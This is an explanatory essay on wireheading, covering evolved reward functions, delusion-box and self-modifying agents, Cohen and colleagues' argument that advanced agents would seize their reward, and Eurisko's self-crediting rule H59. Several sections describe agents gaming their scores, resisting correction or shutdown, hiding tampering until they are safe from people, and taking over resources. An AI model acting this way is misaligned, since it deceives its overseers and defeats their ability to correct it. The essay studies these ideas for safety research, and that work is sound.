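A constant maximum reward and a constant minimum reward affect an agent differently while it is still learning. The agent's estimates of the value of each action start close to 0. If the reward is always 1, the estimate for the first action it tries rises above the rest, so it keeps repeating that action until a random move takes it elsewhere. If the reward is always −1, the estimate for each action falls below those of the untried ones as soon as the agent tries it, so the agent works through all its options. Singh and colleagues saw a useful version of this effect when reward functions that made hunger slightly negative led to much better exploration than ones that set it to 0. For a learner of this kind, a constant maximum is therefore probably worse than a constant minimum, although neither directs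 it to food.

A constant reward can still give an agent a reason to survive if death ends it. An agent that receives 1 for every step it is alive collects more by living longer, so if it could plan and foresee its own death, it would have a reason to avoid carnivores. It would still have no reason to reproduce. This does not help the creatures in Ackley and Littman's world, because they learn from changes in evaluation between one step and the next. It also does not apply to Singh and colleagues' agents, whose lifetimes are fixed.

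Selection removes a creature that always receives the same reward only indirectly, through its behavior. The creature behaves like one that has never learned anything, and it leaves fewer offspring than its rivals if they have learned to find food.

### When constant reward does better

The 2010 paper also tested an agent with a constant reward. The agent lives in a 3 × 3 grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the agent eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent can see a worm only when standing on it. It builds a model of its world from experience instead of using Q-learning. At every step, it works out the best plan under that model, picking at random among tied actions.

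| Reward function | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Mostly for doing things it has not done recently, plus a little for eating | 408.7 |
| Constant (always 0) | 60.5 |
| Only for eating | 1.1 |

With a reward of 0 everywhere, all actions tie, so the agent wanders at random and occasionally finds a worm. A constant reward of 1 would produce the same ties. The agent rewarded only for eating did far worse. It models the world as if only what it can currently see matters, so it expects worms to appear where it found one before, and in most runs it got stuck. The best reward function mostly rewards novelty, which drives the agent to search one corridor after another.

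If offspring are proportional to worms eaten, an agent with a constant reward has a fitness of 60.5/408.7, or 0.15, relative to agents with the best reward function, so s in the mutation–selection formula is 0.85. With an entry rate of 1%, constant-reward agents would settle at about 1.2% of a population of these agents. Among agents rewarded only for eating, they would leave 56 times as many offspring as their rivals. Starting from 1%, they would make up 36% of the population after one generation and 97% after two. So even where reward has no direct effect on copying, a constant reward loses only to rewards that help the learner, and it can beat a reward that misleads the learner, including one that matches fitness exactly.

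Ackley and Littman's world suggests another way for a constant reward to become less harmful to survival. They ran one successful population far beyond the original time limit and saw the Baldwin effect, in which behaviour that creatures first had to learn gradually becomes innate. At first, a creature might have to learn that plants are worth approaching, but its descendants are later born with action networks that already approach them. Ackley and Littman also describe shielding, in which selection no longer keeps evaluation networks accurate because creatures with good inborn behaviour can survive even if their evaluation networks are faulty.

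Under shielding, a constant evaluation would do very little harm. It might even be better than a faulty one, because it would not teach a creature to abandon its good instincts, as a faulty one could. In the formula, s is then close to zero, and even rare mutations could make satisfied creatures common. However, random decay is much more likely to produce a mistaken evaluation than a perfectly constant one, which requires every connection from the senses to have no effect. The population eventually died out, but a single run is not enough to establish whether the decayed evaluations were the cause.

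### Rewards that evolve with match results

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*, used the same division of labour on a much larger scale. They trained a population of 30 agents to play capture the flag, a video game in which two teams try to steal each other's flags. A match is won or lost only at the end, so a beginner can learn very little from the result about which of its thousands of moves were good. Each agent therefore also had an internal reward function that gave a value to events during the match, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent.

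Reinforcement learning trained each agent to increase its internal reward. Meanwhile, a separate process compared the agents by how often they won, replaced weaker agents with copies of stronger ones, and made small random changes to the copies' reward functions. The resulting agents outperformed strong human players.

Larger rewards would not help an agent in this population get copied, because copying depends on wins and not on reward. If an agent valued every event ten times as highly as its parent did, its reward would be ten times larger, but its preferences between events would be the same. Singh and colleagues use this fact to shorten one of their searches, since multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number does not change how their agent behaves.

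Selection against a constant reward might still be slow here, because the process copies what an agent has learned along with its reward function. An agent whose internal rewards had all mutated to zero would start out playing as well as its parent and fall behind only as the others improved. If the others had little left to learn, its disadvantage would be small. In Ackley and Littman's world, by contrast, offspring do not inherit what their parents learned, so each new creature with a constant evaluation must rely on instinct from birth.

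### Habituation and comparison

If reward is useful only because it varies, then reward functions should arguably adjust as life improves. *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2007) makes this case in economic terms. It treats evolution as an employer designing a pay scheme, with happiness as the pay and the number of descendants as the profit. In this model, happiness has upper and lower limits and a person cannot tell two very similar levels apart, so the problem is how best to use a limited scale.

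Suppose, for example, that an animal's happiness runs from 0 to 100, and that the animal can detect a difference of 1 point. Its daily harvest might be anything from 0 to 1,000 berries. If happiness rises evenly over that range, each point stands for 10 berries. But if every patch within reach this season yields between 480 and 520 berries, the animal uses only 4 points of its scale and cannot tell most of the patches apart. If happiness instead rises evenly from 0 at 480 berries to 100 at 520, the animal can detect a difference of less than half a berry.

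Then suppose it moves to a valley where every patch yields between 600 and 640 berries. Every patch scores 100 on the scale that suited its old home. The animal now gets constant maximum reward without having tampered with anything, and it can no longer choose between good patches and better ones. Its scale has to shift upwards to restore that ability, so that 600 berries now gets a low score.

In the simplest form of Rayo and Becker's model, the best scheme puts happiness at its minimum when a person achieves less than some threshold and at its maximum when they achieve more. The threshold is close to what the person could expect to achieve by choosing well, so it rises with their expectations, which is habituation. If other people's success carries information about what is achievable, the threshold should also depend on how they are doing, which gives a reason for envy. The model derives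 these traits from assumptions about the limits of perception. These assumptions seem plausible but are hard to measure, and the model does not establish that human happiness evolved for this reason.

In *The pursuit of happiness* (2022), Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan built on Singh and colleagues' approach to test the idea with simulated learners. They gave agents a reward with up to three parts: the task reward, the difference between the task reward and what the agent had expected, and the difference between the task reward and a level the agent aspired to. Agents with the added parts were less happy, in the sense that their own reward was lower, but they learned faster and collected more task reward than ordinary agents in a wide range of environments.

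Comparison helps mainly by making agents explore. If an agent aspires to more than it is getting, familiar options disappoint it and untried ones look better. Much the same happens to the Q-learner with the negative reward, so part of the benefit may depend on such agents starting with neutral value estimates for untried actions. Dubey and colleagues also found that the agents did worse when comparisons were too strong or when many options were similar. An agent that is never satisfied can keep searching when it would do better to stay put.

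This work is useful for understanding wireheading because it compares adjusting to success with lasting contentment. An agent that adjusts keeps receiving information about what to do next, unlike an agent whose reward stays at the maximum. The contented agent might lose very little in an unchanging world that it has already mastered.

### Creatures that cannot reach the lever

None of these agents can rewrite its reward function during its life, which is the ability that makes wireheading a problem. Ackley and Littman's creatures keep the evaluation network they were born with. Singh and colleagues choose the reward function before the agent's life begins, and the capture-the-flag agents cannot edit their internal rewards. The rewards of Dubey and colleagues' agents change with experience, but by a fixed rule. A permanently satisfied creature can therefore appear only through mutation or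 the experimenter's choice, and greater intelligence does not make a creature more likely to become one.

The results support the view that selection works against constant reward when learning matters and copying follows real performance. They do not estimate the entry rate for agents that can find and use the lever, and that rate might be very high. Researchers have studied that situation separately, in agents that can top up their own needs during an episode (Metoyer 2026, *Satisfied, Not Solving*) and in evolving programs that can tamper with the score that decides which of them get copied.

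How much wireheading harms an agent would also depend on when it happens and how the agent chooses its actions. If an adult creature in Ackley and Littman's world, already good at finding plants, could set its evaluation to a constant, it would stop learning, but its action network would keep its skills and it would go on eating. A Q-learner that switched to a constant maximum would probably keep its habits for a long time too, since the actions it uses most would be the first to rise in value. The planner in the worm experiment would lose its skill immediately, because it makes a new plan at each step. With every plan worth the same, it would go back to wandering at random.

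## Idealised agents that can fake their rewards

Ackley and Littman's creatures could not change their own evaluation networks. Theorists have also studied agents that plan perfectly and can rewrite what they observe or even their own code. No computer could run most of these agents, but theorists can work out what they would do. Whether a perfect planner chooses to wirehead depends on how it judges a future in which its inputs or its reward function have changed. Whether it would then die out is a separate question, and some researchers argue that it would instead become very hard to get rid of.

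### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) put a device called the delusion box between an agent and the world. At each step the agent acts on the world and gives the box a program. The world produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. The first program passes everything through unchanged, but the agent may replace it with any other, including one that ignores the world and outputs whatever the agent chooses.

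Ring and Orseau compare four variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable world consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected value. The variants differ in what they try to increase.

The reinforcement learner receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it programs the box to replace that number with 1. It doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Suppose it gives the box a probability P and expects an average reward of r̄ if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that honest behaviour earns the full reward of 1 whenever there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once

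P > 1/(2 − r̄).

Agents that are bad at their real task have more to gain from the box. An agent that expects an honest reward of 0.5 will use the box by the time it is 67% sure of it, and one that expects 0.9 will do so by the time it is 91% sure.

The goal-seeking agent gets a value of 1 when it achieves its goal, which it can do only once, and each step of delay halves that value. It recognises success by its observations, so it can program the box to produce the observations that indicate success. If achieving the goal takes ten steps and faking it takes three, the agent will use the box once the probability that the box exists exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128.

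The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It makes the box output something easy to predict, such as the same symbol forever.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent mostly leaves the box alone. It tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can, and it learns nothing about the world behind the box from a sequence it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. This solves the problem of the box, but an agent that wants only knowledge has no particular reason to do anything else people want.

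Of the three agents that use the box, the reinforcement learner loses the least. It changes only one number and still receives the rest of each observation. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace the observations themselves, so they no longer see the real ones. Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement learner to a drug user who, unlike a human one, can still reason and take in information. Those abilities make it a much better candidate for survival than the rat at the lever.

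### Judging a change before or after it happens

An agent might also rewrite its reward function and leave its inputs alone. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove that whether it does so depends on how it values futures in which it has changed. They discuss utility functions, which play the same role as reward functions.

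Suppose an agent's reward function counts diamonds. The agent can spend the day fetching ten diamonds, or it can first rewrite the function to return 100 whatever happens. Suppose also that the rewrite takes no time and that the agent would then fetch no diamonds, because it would have nothing to gain from them.

| Kind of agent | Judges the future by | Expects that after a rewrite it will | Value of fetching diamonds | Value of rewriting |
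|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The function in place at the time | Report 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Ignorant | Its present function | Go on fetching diamonds | 10 | 10 |
| Realistic | Its present function | Stop fetching diamonds | 10 | 0 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that the hedonistic agent rewrites its utility function. If the new function gives the maximum in every situation, the agent earns the maximum at every step, which no other plan can exceed.

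The ignorant agent judges by the right function but overlooks how rewriting it would change its own behaviour. It therefore rates rewriting the function and leaving it alone as equally good, and might do either. If it rewrites the function, it never gets the ten diamonds it expected. Everitt and colleagues note that this is typical of agents whose designers assumed that actions affect only the outside world. Such an agent may also wreck its own circuits without seeing any drawback.

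The realistic agent foresees that it would stop working, so it refuses the change. If it starts with an optimal plan, every later version of itself that it actually creates will choose equally well by the original function. It can still make harmless changes, such as replacing its code with a faster version that behaves the same way.

Tomasik says that a wireheading agent evaluates an action using the values it would have afterwards, while a non-wireheading agent uses the values it has before acting. He adds that a non-wireheading agent would take care not to wirehead by accident, since that would also stop it pursuing its present goals.

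In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro made a similar argument about a chess machine whose goal is to win as many games as possible and which records its wins in a counter. The machine could raise the counter without winning. But if its model of the world correctly represents what winning a game is, it can predict that it would win fewer games if it spent its time raising the counter. Omohundro therefore expected AI systems to work hard to avoid becoming wireheads.

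So the effect of greater intelligence on wireheading depends on the kind of agent. It makes a hedonistic agent better at finding the lever and a realistic agent better at avoiding it. In a population of perfectly realistic agents, the entry rate for this kind of wireheading would be zero.

The drawback of this refusal is that a realistic agent defends its present reward function even if the designer made a mistake in it. If the function counts glass beads as diamonds, the agent will resist correction, because it would collect fewer beads once corrected. Everitt and colleagues also point out that the agent may modify itself to stop exploring, or to stop learning what people want, if either activity lowers the value it expects by its present function.

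### When the old function can be fooled

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the result covers changes to the reward function but not changes to the function's inputs. Judging by its present function does not stop an agent from filling its view with fake diamonds, like the one in the grid, because the fakes still score highly by that function. Similarly, their chess-playing agent will not rewrite its reward function, but it might alter the chess program that reports whether it has won.

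One remedy is to calculate reward from the agent's model of the world instead of from raw observations. If the agent added the fakes itself, its model contains fakes and no extra diamonds, so it gains nothing. Daniel Dewey argued similarly in 2011 that tampering leaves evidence in the agent's own history, and that a well-designed function would then treat the affected observations as unreliable.

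This only works if the model is accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this but argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler and more serious problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself. This is a good answer for large errors but less convincing for a small, consistent one, because an agent can navigate, keep itself running and outwit its rivals while being wrong about what counts as a diamond.

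Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, doubts the whole line of argument because no real agent can perfectly predict the effects of changing itself. He writes that an agent that judges such changes correctly 99% of the time will make one unsafe change in every hundred decisions, so a machine that makes trillions of decisions a second will go wrong as soon as someone turns it on.

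This is overstated. Very few of an agent's decisions are about rewriting itself, and many mistakes would not install a constant reward. But errors accumulate. If each rewrite carries an independent 1% risk of corrupting the reward function, an agent has only a 37% chance of keeping it intact through 100 rewrites. If agents make ten rewrites per generation and every corruption leads to wireheading, the entry rate is about 10%, even though all the agents are trying to avoid it.

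### The argument from competition

Competition might still remove agents that wirehead despite all this. Yampolskiy lists this as a possible remedy, alongside hiding the reward function, resetting it at intervals and giving the agent an aversion to changing it. He suggests that as intelligent machines become more numerous, they may compete for limited resources, and that those that wirehead will stagnate while the rest go on improving themselves into the next generation.

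He expects this to work only for machines at or below human level. A superintelligent system, where a failure would matter most, might become a singleton, a single agent that controls everything and so has no competitors to fear.

Even at human level, the argument relies on wireheaders stagnating. Yampolskiy's examples of what he calls counterfeit utility, for which he draws on Omohundro, suggest that whether they stagnate depends on whether others accept the fake. The examples include forged banknotes, paid-for product reviews and students who hack into a school's computers to change their grades. People who fake things in these ways skip the productive work, but they do not stagnate as a drug addict might. A forger can buy food with false notes and a student can get a job with a false grade, so competition works against them only if somebody checks whether the notes or grades are genuine.

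A reward that nobody else sees has no such benefits. The delusion box changes only what the agent itself receives, so rivals will not give the agent resources because of the box. If an agent that uses the box survives, it must be because of what it does after using it.

### Why a wireheader may want to survive

The agents in the first half of Ring and Orseau's paper cannot die, so they have nothing to lose by using the box. In the second half, the world can read and overwrite the agent's code. For comparison, Ring and Orseau introduce a survival agent, which gets a value of 1 at each step if its original code is still in place and 0 otherwise.

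They then consider a simple case in which the world can replace the reinforcement learner with only one other program, a simpleton that always takes the same action and has the box output zero. The learner can set its reward to 1 at every step as long as it keeps its original code, but the reward drops to 0 if the world replaces it. To maximise its reward, the learner therefore has to keep its original code, and if it knows how its world works, it will behave exactly like the survival agent.

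Ring and Orseau call this a statement with a supporting argument rather than a theorem, and they establish it only for this case. They think it holds more widely, and that an agent still learning about its world would come to behave much the same way.

A small calculation shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose an agent has fixed its reward at 1 per step, survives each step with probability q, and discounts later rewards by γ per step. The total value it expects is

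V = 1 + γqV = 1/(1 − γq).

| Discount γ | Value if it survives each step with probability 0.9 | Value if it survives each step with probability 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91.0 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, better protection raises the value from about 9 to about 91. With a discount factor of 0.5, it adds only about a tenth, so a short-sighted wireheader has little reason to protect itself.

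An honest worker also collects more reward if it lives longer, but it may have to give up some reward to become safer. Suppose a worker with a discount factor of 0.99 earns nothing while it builds its defences, and stays at the lower survival rate until they are ready. The defences are then worth building only if they take fewer than about 20 steps. A wireheader earns 1 per step whatever it does, so it loses no reward while building defences, however long they take. Any project that makes it even slightly safer is therefore worthwhile.

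The incentive to stay alive also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Suppose a designer uses only penalties, so the highest possible reward is 0, and an agent that no longer exists also counts as receiving 0. A wireheader at its maximum then gains nothing by staying alive. Adding a constant to every reward can therefore greatly change the incentive, though it made no difference to Singh and colleagues' agents, whose lifetimes were fixed.

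An agent that wants to survive is not necessarily good at surviving, either. Ring and Orseau argue that in some worlds their survival agent will stop exploring. Once it thinks an action is likely enough to delete it briefly, it never tries that action again, so it never discovers that the danger has passed.

The other agents that use the box have an even harder time. The goal-seeker might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then turn on the box. The prediction-seeker needs information about threats to survive, but new information causes the prediction errors it uses the box to avoid. Blocking out that information leaves it vulnerable to any threat it did not foresee.

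### The number on the box and the number on the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) conclude in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent that learns its goal from reward has reason to seize control of the reward and then secure it against everyone else.

Their main example is a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well: reward equals the number on the box, or reward equals the number the camera sees. To test them, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. Its reward is then the number on the paper, which refutes the first hypothesis. From then on, the agent tries to control what the camera sees.

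No reward can teach the agent otherwise, because every reward reaches it through the camera. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a host asks whether people could cover the camera a few times during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that they would need a signal for this, such as a button, and the agent could then conclude that reward is whatever the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. He thinks such tricks might make the camera hypothesis so complicated that the agent never considers it, but he doesn't claim to know that they would work.

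The conclusion rests on six assumptions, which Cohen explains in the interview.

| Assumption | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | Narrow tasks that an agent can do well without such hypotheses |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Agents designed to do otherwise, one of which Cohen has devised |
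| It does not start with a strong bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended | An agent that knows only chess, for which "winning brings reward" is far simpler than a theory about computers |
| It can test the hypotheses cheaply | Agents that care only about the next few rewards |
| An agent with enough possible actions can probably find a way to take over | Agents with very few ways to affect the world |
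| An advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win | Agents only slightly more capable than the people opposing them |

The first four assumptions lead the agent to tamper with its reward, and the last two make it dangerous. In a popular article that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter write that the agent would want to use all the energy on Earth to build a fortress around its camera. Asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans could damage the camera, and more energy can always reduce the risk a little.

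This is the same incentive as in the survival calculation. With a discount of 0.99, raising the chance of survival from 0.999 to 0.9999 per step adds about 8 to a value of 91, and further protection can't raise the total above 100. The gains become tiny, but an agent that already receives the maximum reward has no other use for the energy. If the quantity it maximises included even a small penalty for using energy, the agent would stop adding protection at some point. Cohen responded to a similar suggestion by saying that nobody knows how to build such a penalty into an agent.

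### Objections to the fortress

The podcast's hosts ask why an agent clever enough to build a defence against comets would not simply change the memory cell that holds its reward. Cohen agrees that it might do that too, but says it would be a poor plan on its own, because people would notice and shut the agent down. An agent that plans over a long period therefore needs control over the people who might interfere.

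This reply weakens the argument from competition. If the agent expects people to shut down anything that visibly wireheads, it has a reason to keep doing its job until it is secure. In the meantime, a developer who copies the agents that work best will copy it along with the honest ones. In the mutation–selection formula, its fitness cost s stays close to zero for as long as it keeps doing its job.

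Cohen also doubts that the argument applies to weaker agents. If an agent cannot take over, doing anything that looks bad gets it switched off, so tampering would be a poor way to earn reward over the long term. Yampolskiy's remedy could therefore still work for some agents. The most likely to disappear are those clever enough to tamper with their reward but too weak or short-sighted to protect themselves afterwards.

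Cohen expects several advanced agents to cooperate rather than make the world safer by keeping one another in check. Two equally capable agents could share a defence against comets, and each could have its maximum reward without taking any from the other. He adds that if people built one agent to thwart another, the balance between them would fail as soon as either gained an advantage.

The cooperation argument is hard to reconcile with the fortress argument. If two agents need very little to keep their rewards at the maximum, they have little to fight over, but they also have little reason to take humanity's last joule. If more energy always makes an agent slightly safer, each has a reason to want the other's share, and the other agent is itself a threat to the camera. They might still cooperate because fighting would be even more dangerous, but this depends on how evenly matched they are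 and how well they can monitor each other, not only on reward having a maximum.

The wish for security is also not specific to wireheading. Cohen accepts that an agent that correctly believed in the magic box might also seek power, to make sure the world stayed good. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue more generally that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing any fixed goal about outcomes in a complex environment tends to cause catastrophe, although they consider most known examples of reward hacking benign. If so, a wireheader that plans ahead avoids the disadvantage that the competition argument gives it, but may have no advantage over rivals that plan ahead for other reasons.

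All of this concerns agents that maximise reward by definition, and whether trained networks pursue reward at all is a separate question.

### Wireheaders that stop and wireheaders that plan

Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent might become a wireheader that cares only about surviving to enjoy its false rewards, which is the worst case, or one that does not care whether anyone shuts it down. They do not work out the conditions for each, but their definitions and Ring and Orseau's suggest some of them.

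Suppose an agent's reward function has become a constant. If the agent judges the future by its present function, every future gets the maximum score, including one in which an engineer restores the old function tomorrow, so the agent has no reason to resist. A hedonistic agent judges tomorrow by tomorrow's function, so it expects a lower score if the engineer succeeds and has a reason to stop the engineer. Either agent might resist being switched off if reward ends at that point, but not if its function also assigns the maximum to being off.

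An agent that has no plans or looks only a few steps ahead is more likely to stop. Tomasik imagines a simple light-seeking robot that presses itself against a bulb for ever. It doesn't defend its position, so anything that wants the bulb or the robot's battery can take it. The competition argument applies well to this kind of wireheader.

### Does guarding cost more than growing?

A wireheader that plans ahead may survive for a very long time and still leave no copies. Ring and Orseau's survival agent aims to preserve its own code. A second agent with a separate reward would not raise the first agent's score and might even be a threat to it. A rival that puts the same effort into reproducing could therefore outnumber the wireheader.

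How much this matters depends on whether there is room to grow. Suppose wireheaders never reproduce but survive each step with probability 0.999. Workers increase by 10% per step, counting both births and deaths, and 1% of them then become wireheaders. Wireheaders' fitness relative to workers is 0.999/1.1, or about 0.91, so s is about 0.09. Their stable share of the population is m/s, or about 11%.

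Now put the same wireheaders in a full world with a fixed number of places, where new workers can appear only when a place becomes free. Let q be the probability that a wireheader keeps its place for one more step, and suppose that new workers fill every place that becomes free. If p is the wireheaders' share and m the fraction of workers that then turn into wireheaders, the share is steady when

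p = qp + m(1 − qp), which gives p = m/(1 − q + mq).

| Chance that a wireheader keeps its place for one step | Wireheaders' share of a full world when m is 1% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 91% |

In the last row, wireheaders hold nine in ten places, although none of them has ever reproduced. They accumulate because they rarely leave. Better protection raised their share tenfold, just as it raised the value of the agent's reward tenfold in the earlier calculation.

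These figures are illustrative, and they assume that wireheaders can maintain their protection. If the protection needs a constant supply of energy, and workers are better at gathering energy, the workers may starve the wireheaders out or force their way in. q then falls, and the wireheaders' share falls with it. A wireheader that foresees this has a reason to gather energy too, and to build machines that guard it. It would then be growing in the sense that matters for a contest over resources, even if it never copied itself. Counting copies could badly understate its importance, since one well-defended agent might control more energy than a million workers.

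An uncapped reward would give the agent a reason to expand beyond what safety requires, because it could always store a larger number. Yampolskiy lists the possibility that a machine might convert all the matter in the universe into memory to store an ever larger reward.

The outcome of the contest also depends on the workers' tasks. A worker whose task is to make diamonds spends energy on it that a wireheader can put into defence, so wireheading might be an advantage in an open struggle for resources. A worker whose task is to gather resources and copy itself has no such handicap, and would probably outgrow both the diamond maker and the wireheader.

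## Eurisko's self-crediting rule and the artificial economy built to prevent it

Agents that guard a faked reward are still theoretical, but in the early 1980s Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford University, produced a rule that raised its own score by taking credit for other rules' discoveries. A rule's score affected how much Eurisko used it, so a falsely high score could lead the program to use the rule more.

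### Rules that rewrite rules

Eurisko looked for discoveries in fields such as number theory, chip design and war games. It stored each concept, such as a prime number, a laser gun or a heuristic, as a record with a list of properties. A heuristic is a rule of thumb about what to try next, such as generalising any operation that had often succeeded. Because heuristics were stored as records like any others, heuristics could also examine, change and create heuristics (Lenat, 1983, *EURISKO*).

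This gave the program a rough form of variation and selection. In one run, a heuristic made a variant of another rule by replacing an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The variant's conditions were met far more often, but it was no more useful, so Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new rules against making that kind of change.

Each record had a Worth between 0 and 1000. In the war game, the Worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 as simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to resist them. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* compares this to natural selection. The comparison is fair for guns, whose records could not affect their own Worth, but heuristics were running code that could change theirs.

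Worth only partly determined which heuristics ran. When several applied to a task, Eurisko gave priority, other things being equal, to those that were more specific, faster, older, less demanding of the user or higher in Worth. During the war-game work, Lenat also went through the results about every 12 hours, removing heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. Eurisko's fleets won a national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, and Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win.

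### The rule that signed other rules' work

Lenat devotes a single paragraph to the self-crediting rule. The rule, H59, was one of the first heuristics Eurisko created, and its Worth quickly reached 999. He and his colleagues were excited but could not see what was so good about it. When they monitored it, they found that whenever a new conjecture received a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

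This kind of cheating was hard to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, which would have included any safeguard written into it. Lenat eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify.

Later accounts describe more damage than the paper does. An article on the forum LessWrong, edited by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox, likens self-crediting rules to viruses and says the false credit would make Eurisko use them more often. That is a reasonable inference from the role of Worth, but Lenat reports only that H59's score was wrong and that people noticed, not that the rule ran more often, multiplied or crowded out other rules.

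H59 is therefore good evidence that a faked reward can arise without anyone designing it and reach the top of the scale, but weak evidence about whether such a rule would take over the population. Lenat stepped in, and Eurisko did not copy rules in proportion to their Worth. If it had, and honest rules had a Worth of about 500, a rule like H59 would have grown from 1% of the population to more than half in seven generations.

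He also describes a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. Eurisko happened to eliminate that heuristic among the first, which ended the problem. H59 was not self-defeating in this way, because adding its name to a discovery did it no harm.

### Why some ecosystems breed parasites

Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Comparative Ecology*, treat H59 as a parasite and ask why Eurisko was vulnerable to it. They compare Eurisko with living things and markets, looking in each for strategies that others cannot displace once they are common.

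Animals cannot create matter or energy, but they can take them from other animals by force, so the strategies that last are "teeth and armor". In an idealised market, nobody can seize another's goods, and only a mint can issue money. Participants have to offer something that others will pay for, so the strategy that lasts is to produce useful things and buy carefully. Eurisko's rules had neither restriction. A heuristic could claim the computer's time by asserting that something was valuable.

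The comparison shows that conservation and property rights protect against different things. Conservation prevents a participant from creating its own income, which is why a rat gets no calories from pressing a lever for brain stimulation. But a tapeworm does well by taking energy from its host, even though energy is conserved, so preventing theft also requires property rights.

Miller and Drexler objected that Lenat's protected code would stop parasites only if it contained every rule that assigned value, and then the system could never improve its own standards of judgement. Banning rules from rewarding themselves would not be enough either, because two rules could reward each other. If one heuristic regularly gives another a high rating, the second gains by passing some of the resulting resources back, which increases the first one's influence.

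Miller and Drexler proposed replacing ratings with a currency that heuristics could spend but not create. Suppose two heuristics have 100 units between them, and each exchange uses computer time that costs 1 unit. However highly they rate each other, they will run out of money after 100 exchanges unless someone else pays them. New money would come from people outside the system who pay for solved problems. Miller and Drexler did not build this system, and they describe many of their conclusions as hypotheses to be tested.

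### How the Hayek machine works

Eric Baum, a researcher at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, built an economy of this kind, called Hayek, and introduced it in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996). *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a later version and cites Eurisko as a system that lacked the necessary property rights.

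Each agent in Hayek is a small program with some money. Hayek solves a problem by holding a series of auctions for ownership of the whole world. The owner has the right to act on the world, collect any reward and sell the world to the next owner. In each auction, every agent simulates what it would do and returns a number, which serves as its estimate of the value of the state it would reach. It bids that number, or all its money if it has less.

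The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous owner and carries out its actions. It then receives any payment from the world, plus the winning bid in the next auction. The first owner has no predecessor, so its payment leaves the economy. An owner can avoid selling by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself.

An agent with more than ten times the standard starting capital creates a mutated copy of itself, gives the copy its starting capital and typically takes a tenth of the copy's profits. The machine deletes any agent whose money falls below its starting capital. It also charges a very small tax on computation.

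Money in Hayek is both the reward and most of the selection criterion, as Worth was in Eurisko. Ackley and Littman's creatures had evolved reward functions, which were safe because reward did not count towards copying. Baum let reward count towards copying in Hayek, but tried to make it impossible to fake.

### Three agents and a freeloader

Suppose the world pays 10 for a finished stack of blocks. One agent, the Stacker, pays the world 2 for the unsolved problem and puts the blocks in order. Another, the Closer, pays the Stacker 9, declares the problem solved and collects the 10. The Stacker makes 7 and the Closer makes 1. Together they make 8, which is the 10 the world paid out minus the 2 it took in.

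An Idler that buys the world, does nothing and sells it again would lose money in this economy. The Closer will pay 9 for the finished stack, so the Idler has to bid more, say 9.5. It started with 10 and has only 0.5 left, so it cannot win the next auction too, and the Closer buys the unchanged stack for 9. The Idler has lost 0.5 and is now below its starting capital, so the machine deletes it. A richer Idler could keep the world by paying itself, but it would then collect nothing and lose the whole 9.5.

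The result changes if we drop either rule. Without conservation, the machine might give every buyer 1 unit of new money for taking part. Without property rights, it might split the final reward among all active agents, whether or not they bought anything. Baum and Durdanovic note this second arrangement in classifier systems, an older kind of learning program in which many rules act at once.

| Rules | Stacker | Idler | Closer | Total |
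|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money conserved, property enforced | +7.5 | −0.5 | +1 | 8 |
| Each buyer receives 1 unit of new money | +8.5 | +0.5 | +2 | 11 |
| Active agents share the final reward | +7 | +5 | −4 | 8 |

With new money, the Idler makes a profit of 0.5 without contributing anything. Two Idlers can earn more by selling the world back and forth. The prices they pay each other cancel out, each gains 1 unit per purchase, and as they grow richer they can outbid anyone who would finish the job.

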